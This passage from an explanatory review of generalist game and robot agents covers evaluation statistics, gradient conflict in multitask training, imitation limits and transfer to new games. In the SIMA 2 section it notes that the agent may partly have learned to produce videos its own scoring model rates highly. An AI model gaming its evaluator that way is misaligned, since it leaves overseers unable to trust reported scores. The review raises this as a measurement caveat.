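The window covers a tenth of the episodes or at least 1,000, so one lucky game can't determine the expert score. This is a sensible way to measure an agent's best sustained performance, but that performance can still be poor. On seven of the 51 standard Atari games, Gato's "experts" scored below the average human. In most games they scored far above the average human, so Gato could match the average human in 23 games while averaging only 30.9% of the expert's score on Atari.

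The word "expert" is most misleading in DeepMind Lab. The agent that supplied the data had trained on only the 18 levels with generated maps, so the other 237 were new to it. If it did only slightly better than random play on one of those levels, Gato could score close to 100% by doing the same. The agent may well have been skilled at many of them, but we can't tell from Gato's 91.4%, which shows that Gato copied its demonstrator closely. We would need success rates or human scores to learn whether Gato could do the tasks.

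Success rates avoid the problem of choosing an expert, but they depend on how hard the evaluators make the task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute aimed for robot tasks that their policies would complete about half the time, since differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. They warn that varying the starting positions more widely would change the success rates, and they put more weight on comparisons between policies than on the rates themselves.

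### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times. The first succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every task. The second always succeeds at six tasks and always fails at the other four. Both average 60%, but almost every other summary of their results would differ.

| Measure | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Median success rate | 60% | 100% |
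| Tasks above 50% | 10 | 6 |
| Tasks above 80% | 0 | 6 |
| Succeeds at least once in five attempts (average over tasks) | 99% | 60% |
| Succeeds in all five attempts (average over tasks) | 8% | 60% |

Someone advertising the even agent would report that it scores above 50% on all ten tasks. For the uneven agent, they would report the median score or the number of tasks above 80%.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticise both the mean and the median. A few enormous scores can dominate the mean, while failure on nearly half the tasks can leave the median unchanged, as it does for the uneven agent. They prefer the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten tasks, we can drop two scores at each end, which gives the uneven agent 67%. This reflects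 its failures better than the median of 100%, but readers still can't tell from it that the agent failed four tasks completely.

A *performance profile* avoids choosing a single number. It shows, for every possible threshold τ, what share of the tasks the agent performs at that level or better:

profile(τ) = (number of tasks with a score of at least τ) / (number of tasks)

For the even agent, the curve stays at 100% until τ reaches 60% and then drops to zero. For the uneven agent, it falls to 60% as soon as τ rises above zero and stays there until τ = 100%. The area under each curve equals the agent's mean score, so the curves give the mean and also show how the two agents differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends profiles for distinguishing broad competence from excellence on a small subset of tasks.

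Gato's developers published a curve of this type, but it shows the number of tasks instead of the share. "More than 450 tasks above 50%" is one point on it. In Meta-World, Gato resembles the even agent, because it passed 50% on nearly every task but rarely passed 90%. In the version of the Control Suite that uses measurements, it is closer to the uneven agent, with few scores between 50% and 80%.

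### Average skill and reliability

The last two rows of the table concern reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that users need to know whether an agent fails predictably on particular tasks or fails at random at the same overall rate. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

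where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if every task always has the same outcome, and 0 if every task is a coin toss. The even agent's consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and the uneven agent's is 1.

This doesn't make the uneven agent better. An agent that fails at everything also has a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. If failures are harmless and easy to notice, the even agent is more useful, since it will nearly always succeed within five tries. If a failure breaks something, it is better to use the uneven agent, and only for the six tasks it does well.

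Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy over two years had brought only small gains in reliability. The agents handled tasks on computers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to robots or games, but it is a good reason not to assume that a rising average score means fewer erratic failures.

Measuring reliability requires repeating each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never, which is easy to understand and hard to game. Many evaluations don't provide enough data to do this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for too often reporting a success rate from a single run and too rarely stating how many runs they made.

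### How many attempts are enough

A success rate from a small number of attempts is a rough estimate. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that, over many repeated evaluations, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, as *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives it, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

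where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is about 1.96. For an agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the intervals are:

| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

A policy that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts could be one that usually fails or one that is quite good, but if it succeeds in 120 of 200, we can be fairly confident that it succeeds more often than not. NitroGen's evaluation used only five attempts per task, while Gato's used 50 for each simulated task.

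A perfect record can also overstate a policy's reliability. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, or roughly one failure in six. Comparing two policies takes even more data. Researchers would need about 356 independent trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence, and very few robot experiments are that large.

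Evaluators can run fewer trials per task if they average over many tasks, because the average is steadier than the success rate for any one task. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, uses 10 attempts per task but draws conclusions only from the overall score. It recommends at least 100 attempts for claims about individual tasks. Even an overall score can vary. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran an agent 50 times on each of 54 task variants, then checked what only six runs of each would have shown. The score would usually have fallen between 31 and 39, compared with 35 for the full set. Giving partial credit can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a gap between policies that took 80 trials to establish by counting successes but only 18 by grading progress.

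More attempts don't help support a general claim if they cover too few cases. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about robots handling unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects tried matters, not the number of attempts. Gato's 1,000 attempts at stacking unfamiliar shapes covered only five sets of shapes, and its success rate varied widely between them. The attempts give a precise average for those five sets but a poor idea of how Gato would do on a sixth.

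A network retrained from a different random start may turn out better or worse, and testing the original network more times will not reveal this. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most researchers had been publishing median scores from a handful of training runs, and these medians varied so much that one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. Gato's scores all come from one trained network because training several was too expensive, but Reed and colleagues compared different networks on parts of their benchmarks and noticed no statistically significant variation.

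### What a fair report would contain

A fair report of a generalist would give a full performance curve for each domain, along with the number of tasks and attempts and the raw scores of the random policy and the expert. Readers who disagreed with the developers' choice of reference or weighting could then apply their own. Reed and colleagues came closer to this in 2022 than many later projects have. Their curve separates the domains, and they list domain averages, including the poor ones. Confidence bands would show which differences are too small to take seriously.

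A good evaluation would report held-out results separately from results on training tasks. It would state whether the developers held out a map, a mode, an object, a game or a whole domain, and whether the agent attempted the new task zero-shot or after fine-tuning. Gato's four held-out tasks came from four different domains, which is enough to show that transfer varies. But with only one task from each domain, we can't tell whether Boxing was an unlucky choice or typical of Atari.

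For reliability, the report would show how many tasks the agent completes every time, sometimes and never, and how severe its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average. For a robot arm, the report should count dropping a block and hitting a person separately.

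Finally, the developers should disclose any changes they made for particular tests. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often a policy acts, or how much history it receives, changes the system under evaluation. For example, to make Gato fast enough for the real robot, which needs 20 commands a second, its developers cut its context length to 1, presumably a single timestep, and had it produce all parts of a motor command at once. Gato therefore stacked blocks without the few seconds of history it had when playing Atari.

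## Why one network often does worse than specialists

Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, did so in 44. The gap could come from less practice on each task, interference between tasks, or too few weights, so it doesn't by itself show that breadth reduces skill. The limits of imitation also hold back both networks. These causes have different remedies, and some have little to do with breadth.

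### What the Atari comparison isolates

Reed and colleagues gave the Atari-only network as many weights as Gato (1.18 billion) and also trained it by behaviour cloning, so the architecture and imitation as such can't explain the gap. Imitation could hardly have reached the average human score in more than 44 games, because the agents that supplied the demonstrations fell below that score in the other seven.

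The comparison still changes several things at once. The Atari-only network could use all its weights for Atari, without interference from training on other domains. It probably also trained on more data from the standard Atari games. These made up only 9.5% of Gato's training, and the alternative games another 10%. Reed and colleagues don't state how long the Atari-only network trained, but if it trained for as many steps as Gato, it processed about ten times as much data from the standard games.

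A rough calculation suggests that training only on Atari gave the specialist less of an advantage than it might seem. Gato trained for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in total. About 50 billion of those came from the standard Atari games. The recordings of these games contain only 1.26 billion tokens, so Gato went through them about 40 times on average. More repetition might still have helped, but Gato already had plenty of Atari training. A cleaner experiment would have given both networks the same amount of Atari training and then added the other domains one by one.

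Reed and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with 79 million weights, on all 50 Meta-World manipulation tasks. They trained a separate expert for each task by reinforcement learning, then cloned all the experts into one network. The cloned network succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, averaged over the 50 tasks. Gato, which has 15 times as many weights, averaged 87.0% on 45 of these tasks, but that figure is a share of the expert's return rather than a success rate, so the two aren't directly comparable. Gato also received information from inside the physics simulator that the smaller network did not.

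The small network is a specialist in that it covers only one domain, but it performs nearly all of its 50 tasks reliably with one set of weights. The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't explain Gato's weakness. How much the tasks have in common probably matters more. Meta-World's tasks all involve the same robot arm and a table, while Atari games have little in common beyond the joystick.

In the Gato project, pretraining on more domains helped some tasks and hurt others. Reed and colleagues pretrained networks with 364 million weights on different mixtures of data, then fine-tuned them to stack unfamiliar shapes in simulation. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the one pretrained on everything. But pretraining on everything worked best on two of Gato's held-out tasks, the pole and assembly tasks.

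### When tasks pull the weights apart

One task can damage another during a single training step. A *gradient* lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased, and training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. With several tasks, each has its own gradient, and ordinary training uses their sum.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients *conflicting* when they point more than 90 degrees apart. This is the same as having a negative dot product:

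g_A · g_B < 0

Suppose a network with only two weights is learning Pong and Boxing. Pong's gradient is (6, 2) and Boxing's is (−2, 1). Their dot product is 6 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −10, and because it is negative, the gradients conflict. Lowering the first weight would help Pong and hurt Boxing.

The sum of the gradients is (4, 3). If the step size is 0.01, the weights change by (−0.04, −0.03). For a small step, the change in each loss is approximately the dot product of that task's gradient and the change in the weights. Pong's loss changes by about 6 × (−0.04) + 2 × (−0.03) = −0.30 and Boxing's by about (−2) × (−0.04) + 1 × (−0.03) = +0.05, so the network gets better at Pong and worse at Boxing.

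Yu and colleagues' remedy, *gradient projection*, removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes the other:

new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

Here |g_B|² is 5, so Pong's gradient becomes (6, 2) + 2 × (−2, 1) = (2, 4). The same operation turns Boxing's gradient into (−0.5, 1.5). Their sum is now (1.5, 5.5), which gives the following results for the same step size:

| Update | Change in Pong's loss | Change in Boxing's loss | Total |
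|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | −0.300 | +0.050 | −0.250 |
| Sum after projection | −0.200 | −0.025 | −0.225 |

Both tasks now improve, but the total improvement is slightly smaller. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict alone is not harmful, since following the plain sum of the gradients is the right way to reduce the total loss when steps are small enough. They argue that conflict does damage when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the loss has high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. The dominant task then gains less than estimates like the ones above suggest, and the other task loses more.

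Hessel and colleagues had already addressed the problem of one task dominating by rescaling the returns of Atari games. Projection changes both the direction and size of the gradients, and Yu and colleagues found that changing only the size worked much worse.

In reinforcement learning tests on Meta-World, one network trained with projection learned about 70% of the 50 tasks, while an ordinary shared network learned fewer than half. Separate networks for each task also learned about 70%, but they needed about 15 million more samples of experience. In this case, the ordinary shared network did worse because of how it was trained, and changing the training was enough to match the specialists.

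Later work complicates this explanation. With more than two tasks, the result of projection depends on the order in which the method compares them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that a random order is important for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. *Recon* (2023) measured how often gradients conflicted during training. With methods that alter gradients, conflicts were only slightly rarer than in ordinary joint training, and sometimes more common.

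These findings raise doubts about why Yu and colleagues' method worked, though they don't overturn its results. Projection resolves a conflict for one step, but the tasks may still need different values for the same weights. *Recon* finds the weights where conflict is worst and gives each task its own copy, so the tasks share less of the network. *Mixture-of-World Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, likewise combines a shared core with specialised modules, because a single undivided model predicts poorly when tasks look and behave very differently.

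Gradient conflict remains a popular explanation. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the main reason a shared model may do worse than single-task models. But Reed and colleagues didn't report how often gradients conflicted in Gato, so this is a plausible but unproven cause of its trouble with Atari.

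### How much a larger network helps

If tasks compete for a network's weights, an obvious remedy is to add more weights. Reed and colleagues trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and tracked the average expert-normalised score of each. For the same amount of training, the larger networks consistently scored higher. The researchers expected performance on all tasks to keep rising with more weights, data and computing power.

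The curve is good evidence that Gato was too small to do its best on this mixture of tasks, but weaker evidence that a larger Gato would catch up with specialists, because specialists can also improve with size.

Gato's developers kept it small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. The arm needed a new command every 50 milliseconds and, unlike a simulated game, couldn't pause to wait for one. Even after the developers had adapted Gato for speed, it overran this limit by about 10 milliseconds on the robot's graphics card, and a larger network would have overrun it by more.

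Breadth has a disadvantage unrelated to learning. A network that does every task must run fast enough for the most urgent one, so controlling a robot arm limited the number of weights Gato could use to play Atari. Separate networks could each have been as large as their own task allowed.

### The imitation ceiling

A perfect clone would copy its demonstrator's mistakes too and score the same on average, and an imperfect one usually scores less because its errors compound. This explains why the agents that produced Gato's Atari data still outperformed it, but not the difference between 23 and 44 games, since both of those networks were clones.

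A network trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrator. If developers keep only the demonstrator's better episodes, as Gato's did, a network trained on them may beat the demonstrator's average. Fine-tuned Gato also did better than its expert at stacking unfamiliar shapes. For that experiment, Reed and colleagues kept failed stacks in the training data instead of filtering them out, and conditioned the network on how well each episode had gone.

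In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used this kind of information much more systematically. They trained one transformer on recordings of agents learning 41 Atari games, from their first attempts to their best play. They kept all the bad episodes, which made up most of the data. A model trained only to imitate these recordings would learn to play like a mixture of beginners and experts.

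Their network also learned to predict the *return*, here the total reward still to come in the episode, and to choose an action that fits it. In effect, it learned how an agent tends to act when it is about to score well and when it is about to score badly. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that earlier decision transformers needed a person to specify the desired return. The multi-game version instead sets a target from its own predictions.

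It can't simply ask for the highest possible score, because that may be unattainable from the current position. Instead, it shifts the predicted probabilities towards high returns:

new probability of R ∝ p(R) × exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where p(R) is the network's original prediction and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns it can represent, −20 and 100. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to a return of 20 and 10% to a return of 60. The exponential factor is about 28 times larger for 60, so the probability of choosing 60 as the target rises to about 76%. A return of 100 to which the network gave almost no probability would remain very unlikely. The network then chooses an action that fits the target, and it sets a new target at every step.

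The return-conditioned agent reached 126% of human level across the 41 games, measured by the interquartile mean, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat an otherwise similar agent trained by behavioral cloning in 31 games. Training the cloning agent on only the top 10% of episodes improved it, but not enough to match the return-conditioned agent trained on all of them. The return-conditioned agent could use a bad episode as an example of what leads to a low score.

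Lee and colleagues also compared their agent's three best attempts at each game with the best demonstration, and the agent did better in a number of games. This comparison favours the agent more than an average would, but it shows that the agent can outperform the demonstrations it learned from. Even so, networks trained on a single game remained the strongest. Conditioning on return fixed a weakness of imitation but did not recover all the performance lost by sharing one network across games. The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain because Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run.

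### Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks

Another way past the imitation ceiling is to let the generalist practise. *TD-MPC2* (2023) presented an important step towards this with a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions in a compressed internal form. An agent can use these predictions to compare plans before acting. A single agent could learn up to 80 tasks from two domains, but it learned them from 545 million recorded steps that specialists had collected rather than from its own practice.

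*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended the method to live practice on 200 tasks in ten domains. Its agent, Newt, trained first on 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task and then on its own experience. Newt outperformed other shared agents overall, with an average normalised score of 0.438. Without written instructions, its score fell to 0.371. Instructions helped most in domains where the observations don't show which task the agent is supposed to do.

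Newt did poorly on Atari and on two collections of simulated control tasks, MuJoCo and Box2D, and was often no better there than a simple behavior-cloned policy. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks within these domains are too unlike one another. Their explanation fits the contrast between Gato's results on Atari and the small network's results on Meta-World.

The specialists that supplied Newt's demonstrations each trained for 5 million steps on one task. Newt trained for 100 million steps across all 200 tasks, or about 500,000 per task. If Newt does worse than a specialist after a tenth of the practice, that doesn't prove that sharing one network across tasks made it worse.

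A mediocre generalist can be a good starting point for a specialist. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned Newt separately on 20 new tasks, and after 100,000 steps it averaged 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent trained from scratch.

Newt learns to predict what happens next and uses those predictions to plan. To separate prediction from planning, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MR.Q in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MR.Q also learns to predict what happens next, but only to improve the network's internal description of its situation, not to plan. On the same 200 tasks, it learned faster than Newt and finished with a similar score.

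They also found that enlarging an ordinary reinforcement learning agent's network brought little or no benefit on single tasks, and sometimes hurt performance. Adding the prediction objective improved the agent at every network size. In the multi-task experiments, removing the part of MR.Q that learned these descriptions left many more of the network's units inactive. A network can have enough weights for its tasks and still fail because training leaves many of them unused.

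These newer agents show that training on hundreds of tasks is feasible, but most comparisons are between generalists. MR.Q's progress against Newt doesn't measure how far either agent is from a set of well-trained specialists.

### When sharing matches or beats specialists

The Generalist Embodied Agent, or GEA, provides a more direct test. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, started from a model already trained on images and text. They trained it further on 2.2 million successful episodes from robots, games, navigation and phone apps. In a smaller version of the experiment, they compared a network trained on all domains with networks of the same design trained on one domain each:

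| Benchmark | Trained on all domains | Trained on this domain only |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick (a mobile robot picks up objects) | 57.0% | 54.5% |
| CALVIN (a robot arm follows instructions) | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Procgen (video games, share of expert score) | 24.5% | 23.7% |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 84.7% | 82.1% |

The generalist scored higher than the specialists on all five benchmarks. With around 200 test episodes per benchmark, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, but the difference on CALVIN is too large for that to be likely. All the networks trained for 40,000 updates, so the generalist's updates were divided among the domains while each specialist trained on only one. The generalist did better despite this disadvantage. Gato may have had the same kind of disadvantage on Atari, where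 it did worse than specialists.

Related data probably explains much of why sharing helped. GEA's training included a lot of robot manipulation, which could help with CALVIN, but little that resembled phone apps or Procgen, where the gains were smallest. Pretraining mattered even more for absolute skill. A network with the same architecture but no pretrained weights scored only 9.0% on Habitat Pick and failed completely on CALVIN. But the single-domain networks started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone can't explain the benefit of sharing.

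Sharing is also most attractive when each task has little data of its own. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) created BabyAI agents with different sets of moves and gave each type too few demonstrations to learn its tasks adequately. They then trained a shared planner on the pooled demonstrations, with a separate component to translate plans into each agent's moves. This improved task completion by up to 42.2% over training on one agent's data, though that was the best case in an experiment designed around scarce data. An Atari specialist with billions of recorded tokens has less to gain from other tasks' data.

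Reinforcement learning then raised GEA's skill beyond what demonstrations had achieved. Szot and colleagues gave the full agent a round of it in three domains while continuing to train it on demonstrations from all of them. Its success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% on Habitat Pick and from 15.5% to 50.0% on LangR, a household planning benchmark. Its Procgen score rose from 36.1% to 44.0% of the expert's. Its average in the other domains stayed about the same, so it improved without forgetting its other tasks.

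The finished agent matched strong specialists in some domains. On Habitat Pick it slightly outperformed a specialist that had access to the simulator's internal state (81.0%), and on LangR it came within a point of one trained only on that benchmark. It was far behind on ManiSkill, a manipulation benchmark, scoring 13.6% against 47.8%, which Szot and colleagues attribute partly to a camera view that often hides the objects. On Atari it reached 32.7% of expert performance, barely above Gato and well below the 85% they report for the Atari-only Multi-Game Decision Transformer. GEA's reinforcement learning stage included neither ManiSkill nor Atari, so practising on them might narrow the gap. Practice may not be enough on Atari, though, since Newt practised on those games and still played them poorly.

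## Game agents and whether skill carries over to new games

GEA improved greatly at the tasks it practised. A person who has played many video games can also make reasonable progress in an unfamiliar one within minutes. A generalist agent should be able to do the same if it has learned anything general from its games.

### New levels, new tasks and new games

The easiest test of transfer is a new level of a familiar game, where the rules and controls stay the same. A new task in that game, such as a quest missing from the training data, requires a different result, and a new game can change the rules, controls and goal all at once. An agent that passes one of these tests may still fail the next.

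Even a small change to a game can make an agent fail if it has learned the wrong lesson. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had language-model agents play the same game ten times. The underlying rule stayed the same throughout, but in one of the two conditions the visible details changed each time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly when the details changed, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were less affected. Some of the weaker agents kept choosing a menu position that had worked before, even after the menu had changed.

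Gamer, a 2026 agent trained largely on the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*, did well on two of the game's side quests that its developers had kept out of training. Luo and colleagues report that its success rate on the quests' milestones was 34.4% and 47.9% after pretraining on recorded gameplay. The rates rose to 80.0% and 83.6% after further training on annotated play and then reinforcement learning. But Gamer had trained on roughly 1,000 hours of annotated play in the same game, so these results don't show how it would do in another one.

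Luo and colleagues also describe a test by Yi and colleagues (2026) in which some skill carried over to new games, though how much depended on the game and the task. A small model learned from rule-based programs that played two or three browser games, then attempted two others, *GeoDash* and *Doodle Jump*. It completed a short task in 26 of 30 runs in *GeoDash* and 24 of 30 in *Doodle Jump*, compared with 19 and 12 for the best alternative methods. On a longer task, it made more progress than the alternatives in *Doodle Jump* (39.4% against 24.3%) but had no advantage in *GeoDash*.

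### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind's first SIMA agent, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. It took the screen image as input and controlled the game with a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It had learned language from scratch, so it could handle only the vocabulary in its gameplay data, and it often failed on new situations or instructions.

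*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. The agent receives recent game images and an instruction, then writes text in a fixed format that a simple program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Because its actions are text, the same model can also reason in words before acting or answer questions about what it has found.

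Most of the training data came from people. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out, so the recorded instruction was the reason for the action. These recordings contained no written reasoning, so DeepMind's researchers had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of them. They also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

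The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using only the training games. Each practice task consisted of a saved game position, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

On tasks in those games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time, so their scores understate what they could do without a limit. SIMA 2 remained weaker at combat and at gathering resources. The tests began from saved positions not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar.

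The researchers kept two games out of training: *ASKA*, a survival game about building a Viking village, and *Minecraft*. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the original SIMA did so in only two. This mainly measures breadth, because each category had 15 starting configurations and completing tasks in a category doesn't mean succeeding from all 15.

For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of selected *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of selected *ASKA* tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game. They caution against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time, while agents failed by exploring badly.

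The comparison counts only first attempts because people picked up the basics within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. A low first-attempt score therefore fairly describes a person's starting point but understates their skill at new games. *Minecraft* is also not entirely new to SIMA 2, since Gemini had already learned a good deal about the game from its general training data. *ASKA* is probably a cleaner test because it became available to players only in June 2024.

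Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The SIMA 2 paper treats this as evidence that training on text and images doesn't produce skilled control, which has to be taught.

This training lowered the Gemini model's scores by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test, all relative to the original scores. The researchers call these losses minor. Losing almost a fifth of the science score seems more than minor, but it is far less severe than the complete loss of conversational ability that other projects have seen after training only on actions.

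### Practising without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game by practising. One Gemini model uses the current scene to propose a task that the agent can probably do. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success, and unnecessary actions lower the score. The researchers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process with the improved agent.

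They tested this in *ASKA*, at first with a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people with several hours' experience of the game.

One weakness of this comparison is that the same scoring model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to produce videos that this model rates highly. The researchers had checked the model's ratings against people's preferences, but only on a small set of recordings.

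A more convincing result comes from *ASKA*, where a person guided the agent through the game's sequence of tools and buildings after it had practised tasks chosen by Gemini. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The researchers also had SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates explorable 3D worlds. It then did better on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These tasks mainly involved finding and walking to things, so the results show that navigation skills can transfer between quite different settings. SIMA 2's higher scores in *ASKA* came after practice in that same game, so they show that it can learn a particular game without human demonstrations, but not that its skill carries over to new games.

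### Recovering actions from internet videos

SIMA 2 relied on participants DeepMind recruited and games it licensed. NitroGen's developers instead collected 71,000 hours of internet videos in which the player displayed a small picture of the controller with the pressed buttons lit up.

To find the controller in each video, *NitroGen*'s software compared 25 frames with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A neural network then identified which buttons were pressed in each frame and located each joystick on an 11 by 11 grid. The developers had trained this network on 8 million artificial frames. They had drawn the controllers in these frames themselves, so they knew the correct answers. In a test on recordings with known inputs, the network identified 96% of button states correctly. It was less accurate for joysticks, with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match).

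NitroGen's developers removed stretches of video in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a policy trained on them was idle too often. This left 40,000 hours of video. They also hid the controller display in the corner of the remaining videos so that NitroGen could not learn to copy the player's inputs from it.

The developers tested NitroGen's transfer to two games, a dungeon game seen from above at an angle and a 3D action role-playing game. They pretrained it on everything except the test game, then fine-tuned it on that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on the test game, using the same game data and computing budget. Pretraining improved task completion by 10% on average. With only 30 hours of data from the test game, the improvement reached 52% on one type of task.

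These are relative gains. If the network trained from scratch completes 40% of its tasks, a 10% relative gain brings it to 44%, and a 30% gain brings it to 52%. An increase to 44% is a modest improvement from pretraining on more than a thousand games, although 52% would be very useful to someone with little data. Two test games are also too few to show what is typical. Because the comparison network had no pretraining, the experiment can't separate the benefit of many different games from the benefit of more data.

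NitroGen's design also limits what it could do in a new game without fine-tuning. It chooses its next actions from a single image, because adding earlier frames didn't help in the developers' tests. It therefore has no record of what its last action did and can't work out unfamiliar rules as it plays.

Game-TARS (2025), a related agent, learned from recorded keyboard and mouse actions instead of controller inputs. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) groups it with SIMA and NitroGen as attempts to scale up learning from demonstrations.

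### Which skills carry over

Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on gameplay in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and model size. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the results, more data improved performance in the training worlds, while more variety helped in related worlds but only a little in distant ones. Early in training, the models got better at handling the interface, which helped in all kinds of worlds. Later, they learned more about particular worlds, which helped only in those and similar ones.

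This would explain much of the evidence on transfer. Many games use the same keys and mouse movements, so an agent that has learned to steer a camera or hold a key for the right length of time can reuse that skill, but knowledge specific to one game, such as where to find iron, is of little use in another.

A smaller experiment shows how narrowly game skills can transfer. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trained seven policies, one on each combination of three types of gameplay: combat, running and jumping through obstacle courses, and dodging. It then tested them on one new game of each type. Policies without combat training scored zero in the shooting game. In the other two games, policies without the matching type of training did about as well as random play.

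Training on obstacle courses even made policies worse at the dodging game, because they had learned to keep running forward and so fell sooner. Combat training took up just as much of the training mixture without causing this drop, so less practice at dodging doesn't fully explain it. Each policy played only ten episodes per game, but complete failure without the relevant training is hard to attribute to chance.

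Broad training may still make a new game easier to learn. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested this with models that predict the next image of a game but don't play it. Before training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of images exactly. After brief training on 1,000 moves from human play, a model pretrained on two games predicted 26.8% exactly, and one pretrained on 20 games predicted 35.3%.

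The variety of games seemed to matter more than the amount of data. Training on two recordings from each of 20 games led to 34.0% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for a similar amount of data made up of all the recordings from four games. The study used only five new games and one pretraining run per model, so the exact numbers may not replicate. But as with NitroGen, broad pretraining helped once the model had some data from the new game.

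### Scores against people

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on browser games. The game pauses while a model decides what to do, and the evaluation measures progress from the game's internal state. If the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent keeps its best progress. This makes the progress score quite forgiving, so the success rate better indicates whether an agent can complete a task.

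*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to produce training data for many games without human players. A coding agent adapts existing web games so that software can set tasks and check the results. A vision-language model then plays from images of the screen, while another coding agent writes a program to play each game. Both report faults in the games, such as a key that does nothing, and the first agent fixes them.

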